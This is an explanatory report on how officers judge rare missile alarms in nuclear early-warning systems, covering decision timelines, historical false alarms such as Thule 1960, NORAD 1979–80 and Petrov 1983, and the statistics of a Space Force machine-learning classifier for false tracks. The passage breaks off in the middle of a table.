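# Human judgement of rare alarms in automated nuclear early warning

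## How does a missile warning reach a decision, and where do people judge it?

Nuclear early warning means detecting missiles fired at a country while they are still in flight, so that its leaders can act before the warheads land. Satellites and radars supply the data, computers turn it into alarms, and military crews judge whether an alarm is real. The sensors and crews are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger network through which leaders receive warning and give orders to nuclear forces. The American network has grown piece by piece since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

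When a missile alarm sounds and the software gives it the highest reliability rating, an officer has a few minutes to decide whether to believe it, as a Soviet lieutenant colonel had to in 1983. A wrong decision could start a nuclear war if the alarm is false, or lead to the loss of the country's land-based missiles and perhaps its government if the alarm is real. Engineers are now introducing machine learning to remove false missile detections before an operator sees them, which may change how often officers face such alarms and what those alarms look like.

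The word "false" can describe errors of very different seriousness. A track is a series of sensor detections that software has joined into one moving object. A false track looks like a missile but comes from something else, such as sunlight, a fire or sensor noise, and sensors produce thousands of these a month. A false alarm, which is far rarer, is a warning of an attack on the country when there is no attack. The worst mistake would be a decision to retaliate against an attack that did not happen, which no state has ever made.

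### From a hot plume to the president

In the American system, the first sign of an attack is the heat of a missile's exhaust. For half a century, the United States used Defense Support Program satellites to detect it. Each was a large spinning cylinder with an infrared telescope set at an angle, so that every turn swept the telescope across the Earth and ground crews could plot a missile's path from its exhaust (Day, 2026, *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside a payload container*). The first satellite went up in 1970 and the last in 2007. The Space Force retired the final two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

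The Space-Based Infrared System has now taken over from them. According to the Taiwanese news report *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗* (林, 2026), it has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and four sensors on satellites in elongated elliptical orbits. The first launch of the next generation may slip to 2029. Upgrades on the ground have moved faster. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, accepted new data-processing software under a programme called FORGE. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, says the software is more accurate, faster and more automated.

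The work at Buckley is unusually well documented for a secret operation. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM STRATEGIC INSTRUCTION 534-16 “MISSILE WARNING AND NUDET DETECTION OPERATIONS”*, analyses a redacted 2011 instruction from U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it, but the basic structure probably survives. STRATCOM divides the work into three stages. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the missile's location and heading whether it threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means passing the result to command centres. An operator who recognises solar glare can hold a report back, but the instruction's wording also allows the sensor system itself to release a notification, so one could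 go out without that check.

Crews at Buckley routinely see real missiles, though not ones heading for North America. Hayes, drawing on a 2025 online video about the base, reports between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, and in recent wars the daily number has reached the hundreds.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public account of the minutes that follow. Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out the American response to a land-based Russian missile. The table follows his timings. The right-hand column adds the human checks described by Hayes and in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required.

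| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who can stop the alarm, and on what information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and sends the data to several command centres at once | The warning squadron's crew, from an infrared track: place, time, heading |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America | Teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, from the satellite data and the state of world affairs |
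| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers alert the president and call in advisers | Senior commanders, from the teams' report |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options | The president, mostly from what others say on the line |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | The warning teams, now with a second kind of sensor |
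| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates | The president, with the radar result if it has arrived |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order; the Pentagon transmits it; launch crews verify it | Nobody judges the warning; crews check only that the order is authentic |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Nobody |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land | |

The order of the rows matters more than any single figure because the teams must state their confidence by the fourth minute, while the radars provide no data until the tenth at the earliest. The judgement that prompts the call to the president therefore rests on infrared data and whatever the crew knows about the world that day.

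Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary. Blair's timetable leaves about seven minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite an estimate of twelve at most, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, allows two or three at best. They differ on how long it takes to confirm that an attack is under way and to launch the missiles. Brown and Lewis, for example, allow two minutes to launch land-based missiles, while Blair allows five minutes from the president's order to the first launch and ten to the last.

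Chambers and colleagues argue that assessment and deliberation lead back to each other in practice, rather than following a fixed sequence. They point out that a president may take as long as he or she likes and may decline to launch at all. They also see the conferences as a strong filter. These are telephone and video calls that bring in increasingly senior officials. Most never involve the president, and participants can end one once they trace its cause to a false warning. By their account, staff have correctly identified every past false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision.

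Cold War figures support their claim that fewer events reach each higher stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how this worked in the mid-1980s. A launch anywhere in the world set off a Missile Display Conference, in which NORAD's command director rang the sensor sites and quickly told everyone on the line whether North America was in danger. The next level was a conference to evaluate possible threats, and the level above that was a threat assessment conference. The two lower kinds became more frequent as relations with Moscow worsened, but in the tally that Hayes reproduces, only six events reached a threat assessment conference.

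Computers were part of this chain long before machine learning. In the late 1950s a network called SAGE linked warning systems to the centres that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). NORAD's warning computers went into operation in 1966, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), and by the mid-1980s sensors were sending launch data to NORAD automatically. By 2011 software also combined sensor data into event reports and deleted duplicate messages. People still assigned the confidence rating, judged whether an attack was under way and chose the response.

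### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

An attack detector can be an officer or a classifier (software that assigns a track to a category, here real missile or not). If there is an attack, the detector either reports it, which is a hit, or fails to, which is a miss. If there is no attack, the detector either raises a false alarm or lets the event pass, which is a correct rejection. Misses are a realistic possibility. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the American coast to reach their targets undetected.

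Both errors depend on the threshold, the amount of evidence that the detector requires before it reports an attack. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer attacks, but more harmless events set off the alarm. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, STRATCOM acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

American forces apply two warning thresholds to data from much the same satellites. For theatre warning, which protects troops from short-range missiles, commanders want reports fast and accept more false ones, because a soldier who takes shelter unnecessarily loses very little. Strategic warning, which reaches the president, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes considers that requirement close to delusional, because real data in a crisis will usually be degraded.

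How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present. In an invented example, a system examines 10,000 launches and other events, exactly one of which is an attack on the country. The system catches 99% of attacks and mistakes one in 1,000 harmless events for an attack. The 9,999 harmless events therefore produce about ten false alarms, against one real alarm. An alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real, even though most people would call the system highly reliable.

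A higher threshold might let only one harmless event in 10,000 set off the alarm, instead of ten, but raise the chance of missing an attack from 1% to 10%. Nearly half of all alarms would then be real. With the original threshold, about half would also be real if ten of the 10,000 events were attacks. Real prevalence is far lower than in either example, since no nuclear missile attack on the United States has ever taken place. An officer is right to ask whether the world situation makes an attack plausible, because that is a way of estimating prevalence.

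### A second kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. In the American system, according to Chambers and colleagues, a signal must pass this test before anyone may assess it as a viable threat. They quote the Pentagon's requirement of "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

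The invented numbers show why the rule that both sensors must report an attack is worth its delay. If the radar has the same error rates as the satellite, and their errors are independent, both will mistake a harmless event for an attack once in a million such events. An alarm from both is then real about 99% of the time. The pair catches slightly fewer attacks than one sensor alone, 98 in 100 instead of 99.

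That depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Many are, because sunlight that causes a false detection in an infrared telescope should not produce a radar echo. A second satellite would help less because it also measures infrared light, although viewing the plume from another angle gives a better fix on the missile's position. No pairing of sensors protects against a fault in a computer that handles data from both. Coverage can also fail. STRATCOM grades each type of sensor green when it covers at least 75% of a threat area and red when it covers less than 25%, so a radar outage may leave a crew with one source for a whole region.

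### Why the clock runs so fast

The deadline in Blair's timetable comes from silo-based missiles, which cannot move. A president who wants to use them before they are destroyed must launch on warning, meaning after sensors detect the attack but before its warheads land. Submarines at sea are not under this deadline, and in Blair's sequence American submarines begin firing only at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

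Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the bombers and land-based missiles, favoured "fire on warning" as an answer to Soviet submarines that might strike the silos, according to a 1968 command history published by the National Security Archive (2019). The option entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Successive administrations have kept it but say they do not rely on it. Chambers and colleagues argue that the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive strike on American forces that looked likely to succeed, which they think is extremely unlikely. They would keep the option because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try.

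A submarine-launched missile leaves less time to decide because it can be launched much closer to its target. Blair's timetable assumes a flight of about half an hour. If the flight took fifteen minutes, to use an illustrative figure, the warning teams would still need until minute four to report their confidence. A 1975 RAND study among the Archive's documents put the time from a presidential decision to American missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. That would leave about four minutes to find the president, explain the situation, obtain a radar confirmation and decide.

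### Russia and China

The Soviet Union feared a strike on its leaders even more than the United States did, and it prepared to retaliate even if they were killed. Brown and Lewis describe Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that Moscow deployed in 1985. Missiles fired at the start of a nuclear exchange would carry radio equipment instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to surviving forces. In principle, this takes pressure off the officer who judges a warning, because retaliation no longer depends on believing the alarm in time. The Clinton administration was still worried enough about the quality of Russia's warning system to agree with Moscow to exchange early-warning data, but the joint centre that the two governments planned never opened.

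China is the newer case. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that it has all the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture in place. It also has infrared satellites and large radars, so it could practise dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not. They find that Chinese military writers prize speed of reaction and treat false alarms mainly as an engineering problem. They cite a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, which found that the writers, unlike their American counterparts, worried chiefly about misses.

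Richter and Tom admit that they cannot say this with high confidence, and their caution is warranted. Engineers publish on engineering, and a journal is unlikely to print a rule about who must confirm what before a nuclear launch. Their point about data fusion is better supported. Researchers linked to the Chinese military want software, often machine learning, to merge the readings of many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working when one fails. But an officer who receives only the merged assessment may be unable to tell whether satellite and radar each detected a missile or whether one very strong signal produced the result.

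## What caused past false alarms, and how did people recognise them?

In the best-documented American false alarms, officers usually found the mistake by checking one source of data against another, often within a few minutes. The causes had little in common and included the Moon, a test scenario, a 46-cent chip and real missile launches.

### How often the system raised a question

The most useful official counts come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated after false alarms in June 1980. The report gives the number of conferences that duty officers held at each level of concern.

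| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

Officers considered a possible threat to the continent about twice a week, and consulted senior commanders four times in eighteen months. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president. Crews also held routine conferences when they moved or reconfigured a sensor, so the number of routine conferences is not a count of false tracks.

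The counts are weakest for failures inside the computers. NORAD staff told the senators that a computer or communications device might transmit false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such failures before June 1980. Any estimate of the risk of war that uses these counts has the same gap.

Sources disagree on how many threat assessment conferences were held. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, puts the event below that level.

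### The Moon and a falling rocket

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, which had been in service for only days, picked up the rising Moon and set off a level five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time. Wright (2015) reports in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%.

A radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. The Moon's echo can then look like a later pulse returning from a much closer object.

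NORAD's computers were supposed to calculate where incoming missiles would land, but this time they produced no predictions. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false for this reason, according to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command. The object also moved too slowly for a missile. It took 20 minutes to pass from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, about two-thirds of an intercontinental missile's whole flight time.

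Accounts of the mood that night conflict. The official history describes a routine dismissal, while Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent and bombers waiting on runways. It says an engineer, Brainerd Holmes, worked out the cause at home from a description over the telephone. A popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, says people doubted the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York and Moscow was unlikely to bomb its own leader. The missing predictions are the better-supported explanation, since Time also mentioned them when it reviewed a television reconstruction of the night.

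Engineers soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer. Electrical interference, some of it from vehicles driving near the radar, then set off more false alarms. After that, satellites and their fragments caused false alarms until engineers modified the radars again in July 1961.

Objects in orbit were still causing false alarms in 1979. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon's command centre connected William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

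The duty officer did not raise the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact passed. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Waiting for the impact was a low-risk test because the missile, if there was one, was due to land in the sea, but nobody could have used this test for a warhead aimed at Washington.

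Odom added that a few weeks earlier another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and that the report was accurate because the radar was following a falling space object. A radar crew can therefore be right to trust a track that the command centre would be wrong to treat as an attack.

### A test scenario on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning system, which automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a report that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's operations staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. They could learn little from the numbers,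 because people who write such scenarios want them to look like real attacks.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had better information, because some sensors sent data straight to them as well as through NORAD. Within a minute they saw that the direct data did not match the data from NORAD. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. That is quick, but in Blair's timetable the warning teams have to state their confidence by the fourth minute.

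Tensions with Moscow had worsened over the previous year, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), so relations were not especially calm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* nevertheless gives calm relations as another reason officers were sceptical from the start. Brown's report to Carter attributes the officers' doubts entirely to the sensor data.

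Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. However, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he also had a strong reason to reassure the president. His report does not establish what individual crews heard.

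A well-known story about this alarm may describe a real telephone call about a different one. In the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Odom wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and tells him of 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rings again to say that other warning systems show nothing. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* places the alarm shortly before nine in the morning, which was not the middle of the night anywhere in the United States.

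According to the National Security Archive, test software had somehow transferred its data to the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of work, and their commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then built a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. GAO expected this to prevent a repeat, although the engineers had not found out exactly how the error happened.

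The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A senior State Department adviser, Marshall Shulman, complained that false alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them.

### Zeros that turned into twos

Seven months later, another false alarm produced missile counts that looked wrong. Brown's account to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), begins with this episode, which lasted six seconds on 28 May. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles, while the count at the Pentagon's alternate command centre was 9,000. Officers saw at once that something was wrong and took no action.

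The same fault returned in the early hours of 3 June and lasted much longer. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, within seconds, 200. In under two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and later filled again, this time with intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and later showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

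Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected a missile, the reported launches did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers varied widely between command posts. An officer with a single screen would have had only the launch pattern to go on. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), notes that large counts such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020 had also appeared suddenly.

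NORAD constantly sent messages to check that its lines to the other command posts were open. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in a device that prepared the messages for transmission changed some zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its staff had no display of the outgoing messages.

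The incident continued after people recognised the alarm as false. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put recognition at two to three minutes, but the threat assessment conference did not close until 32 minutes after the first false display. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling a conference at that level also set off protective measures, which put another military aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, in the air.

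Bomber crews also reacted to the warning whether or not anyone believed it. Brown explained that in the 1950s and 1960s some armed bombers had always been in the air. Now the bombers waited on the ground, so crews had to get ready at any sign of attack, however doubtful, or risk losing the aircraft.

NORAD installed software to detect a repeat and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June false missiles appeared on the displays again, the software failed to detect them, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

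The repairs that followed made warnings easier to check. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages, and the line checks no longer looked like attack warnings. Under new procedures, Strategic Air Command would generally wait for data directly from the sensors, or for medium or high confidence from NORAD, before sending crews to their aircraft.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the episode had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and only people could order a response. Bowsher (1985), then head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering an attack. Bowsher also reported that false events were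 still happening.

After the officers decided the data were wrong, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the cause. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### Five missiles in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported a missile coming from the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the event as a malfunction. The most likely explanation is that Oko's satellites detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which resembled missile exhaust.

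Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told the BBC in 2013 that the word "launch" lit up on a red screen and that the computer rated the alarm's reliability as the highest. The system then reported four more launches. Operators looking for the missiles in visible light saw none, but Petrov said that under the rules he could not overrule the computer based on their reports. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

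His main reason, he told the Washington Post in 1999, was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. He put the odds that the alarm was false at about even, and knew he was right only after more than 20 minutes had passed without an explosion.

The reasoning was good, but it assumed that an American first strike would be large. A small one, perhaps against command centres, would have looked much the same on his screen. The political situation also gave him little reason to think an attack unlikely. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were at their worst in years.

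Analysts still dispute how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Blair held that the whole Soviet system was then geared to expect an attack and retaliate fast. If he was right, and Petrov had reported a real attack, leaders could have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The size and readiness of the arsenal support his argument. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that at its peak the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads on alert for use at short notice.

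The other reading starts from Petrov's role, which was to evaluate data for superiors who had other sources. He could not launch anything. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the system as having two main components, satellites and a network of radars. The radars would have found no warheads, however convincing the satellite data looked. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar case in 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York, insisting that no Soviet or Russian leader would even have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of one system.

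The second reading is more persuasive about how the system was supposed to work, but less so about what frightened people would have done. Radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, well into their flight. Until then, Soviet leaders would have had a satellite warning and, if Petrov had judged it real, his report supporting it. They would probably still have had several decisions to make before a launch, but nobody had to make them because Petrov reported a false alarm.

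### Real launches that looked like attacks

In two other cases the sensors had detected real rocket launches. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. American officers were used to launches from that area, but this time one missile's threat fan, the range of places where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

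Odom joined the conference within a minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), he reported that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then, Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft had begun to roll. Odom thought the conference might have been unnecessary but that the officers were prudent to call it. He reported two missiles, whereas Hart and Goldwater reported four.

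On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast, multi-stage rocket rise from a region where American submarines patrolled. It resembled a Trident missile, and a single missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

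Russian officers recognised the alarm as false after several minutes, when they could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory. It came down near Spitsbergen. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time. Some observers suspected him of exaggerating to distract from the war in Chechnya, so it is uncertain how seriously anyone considered a response.

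Five years after the launch, Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's warning radars and satellites were breaking down, which raised concern about the country's ability to make such checks.

### Which of these could a classifier have removed?

A track classifier can remove a false alarm only if the alarm began as a track and the object was not a missile. The Moon over Thule, the rocket body off Oregon and the sunlit clouds of 1983 meet both conditions. Software could in principle have learned to distinguish each from a missile by its speed, the shape of its path or the way its brightness changed.

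Thule's radar had been working for only days, and nobody had recorded its returns from a rising Moon. According to Wright, the designers had not considered the problem until the radar was in use. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that software built from fixed rules often performs poorly in novel situations. A machine-learning classifier would have needed suitable examples, and one trained before October 1960 would have had none of the Moon.

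A classifier could not have resolved the other cases. In June 1980 there was no track to examine, because the error arose after the computers had finished analysing the sensor data. The test scenario of November 1979 bypassed the sensors, and a classifier further along the chain might well have accepted its simulated missiles, which programmers had designed to look real. In March 1980 and January 1995 the rockets were real, so a classifier that labelled them as missiles would have worked as intended, but people still had to work out where the rockets were going and why.

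| False alarm | Cause | What exposed it | Time to recognise it | Furthest known response | Could a track classifier have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Natural phenomenon: echoes from the Moon | Physical check: no predicted impacts | Unknown | Highest NORAD alarm level; accounts of bombers on runways | Yes, with earlier examples |
| Off Oregon, October 1979 | Harmless object: a rocket body falling from orbit | Silence from a second radar; physical check: impact time passed | Minutes | Threat assessment conference | Probably |
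| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data in the live system | Silence from satellites and radars | Doubts within 1 minute; judged false in under 6 | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | No |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Real launch misread | Physical check: missiles landed in Kamchatka | About 5 minutes | President's command aircraft began to roll | No |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Hardware fault: a failed chip | Silence from all sensors; implausible and conflicting numbers | 2 to 3 minutes | Bomber crews started engines; on 3 June a command aircraft took off | No |
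| Oko, September 1983 | Natural phenomenon: probably sunlight on clouds | Implausible number of missiles; silence from radars | Minutes to judge; over 20 to be sure | Petrov reported a malfunction to headquarters | Yes, with earlier examples |
| Norway, January 1995 | Real launch misread | Physical check: path led away from Russia | Several minutes | Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, by his own account | No |

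## How does machine learning filter false missile tracks?

The best-documented attempt to build a track classifier for missile warning is a US Space Force project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. Anita McCorvey, whose team maintains the missile-warning satellites, entered the idea in a staff competition in 2022 and won $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million. The defence company Northrop Grumman is developing the software. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives most of the public figures. Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false events for every real one. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the software could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events.

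By those figures, about five events a month are real. The other 6,495 or so are false tracks, or one every seven minutes. An 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false tracks, or about one every half hour, and crews would still see about 240 of them for each real event.

Crews routinely dismiss these tracks, which Sodders calls "false alarms", so cutting them by 80% does not mean 80% fewer false alarms of an attack on the country.

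Five real events a month is also hard to reconcile with other official counts. The Space-Based Infrared System detected nearly a thousand missile launches in 2019, or about 80 a month, according to Air Force Times' *Liftoff to orbit in under an hour*. In *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, Grim quotes a general who said in July 2025 that crews had tracked thousands of launches in two years. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* puts the number in the war in Ukraine at more than 11,000. Perhaps only certain missiles qualify as real events in the Space Force's ratio, or perhaps the ratio describes an earlier stage of processing than the monthly total does. The figure of five a month comes from dividing one published number by another and may never have been counted directly.

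### Why better sensors produce more false tracks

Infrared satellites detect heat from many sources besides missiles. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists explosions, fires and plane crashes among them, and puts non-missile events at thousands a year. More sensitive sensors detect smaller fires and fainter reflections along with dimmer missiles. "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024.

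Electronic noise can also cause false detections. Software reports a detection when a point in the image stands out from its background by more than a set amount, and noise sometimes produces such a point by chance. Suppose an image has a million points and the noise follows a bell curve. If the software requires a point to stand out by five standard deviations, noise will cause a false detection about once in every three or four images. If engineers lower the requirement to four, to catch missiles that are a fifth dimmer, noise will cause about 32 false detections in every image.

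Tracking removes most of these detections, because random points rarely line up from one image to the next as a moving object would. The false tracks that remain tend to come from the scene itself. *False track discrimination in a 3D signal/track processor* (Attili, Fries and colleagues, 1996) describes a system that needed low thresholds to detect moving targets at long range. At those thresholds, real backgrounds produced false tracks, and the system needed another stage of software to recognise them.

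In 2019 the Air Force accepted Block 20, an upgrade to the American ground system that suppressed background clutter so that the satellites could detect dimmer targets, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. More satellites are coming, and McCorvey's team expected them to increase the number of tracks, both real and false. If false tracks grew fivefold, a filter that removed 80% of them would leave crews with as many false tracks as before the increase.

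### From past tracks to a threshold

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples, which McCorvey's team proposed to take from the logs of past operations. Each track must be labelled real or false, and the label's accuracy depends on the judgement behind it. If a crew once dismissed a real missile as solar glare and nobody corrected the log, the classifier would learn to make the same mistake, and a test against that log would score the mistake as correct.

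The software next reduces each track to a list of measurements, called features. Sodders mentions dozens, including motion, speed and altitude, and Stengel adds shape. These would help because a powered missile climbs and accelerates for a few minutes until its engine burns out. A forest fire stays in place, and a patch of sunlit cloud may drift but does not accelerate upwards.

The Space Force has not said which kind of classifier it uses. Published research describes much simpler ones. In *Analysis of small infrared target features and learning-based false detection removal*, Kim (2014) trained standard classifiers on eight features of small infrared targets. One of the classifiers was AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a weighted vote. Each rule might test only whether a single feature is above or below some value.

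Training produces a formula that turns a track's features into a score for how likely it is to be a real missile. Someone then has to choose the score below which the software rejects a track. That choice depends on how much worse it is to lose a real missile than to show an operator one more false track. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and a track has a probability *p* of being real. Discarding the track has an expected harm of *p* × *k*, while keeping it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so discarding is better only if *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1).

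Astronomers face a milder form of this problem. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) describes a neural network that scores short tracks as real or bogus. To avoid losing real objects, its designers weighted errors on real tracks four times as heavily as errors on bogus ones during training, and accepted that more bogus tracks would get through.

With *k* at four, the formula discards any track that is less than 20% likely to be real. That rule would be disastrous in missile warning. If only about one track in 1,200 is real, then a track whose features are no more typical of real tracks than of false ones has a probability of about 0.08%, and the software would discard it. The weight on a lost missile has to be well above 1,200 for the software to keep such a track. At a weight of 100,000, the software would discard only tracks with less than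 about a one in 100,000 chance of being real.

The 80% figure therefore applies to one threshold setting. A setting that removed more false tracks would also be more likely to remove the tracks of real missiles.

### What "no real event discarded" proves

If software misses none of *n* real missile tracks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because software that misses a share *m* of real missiles has a chance of (1 − *m*) to the power *n* of missing none out of *n*, and that chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*.

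The key number is how many of the 100,000 tracks were real missiles, but it is not public. The table shows how much depends on this number. The last column uses the 2019 figure of roughly a thousand launches a year.

| Share of real tracks in a sample of 100,000 | Real tracks | Highest miss rate consistent with zero misses | Real missiles lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,201, as in daily operations | 83 | 3.6% | 36 a year |
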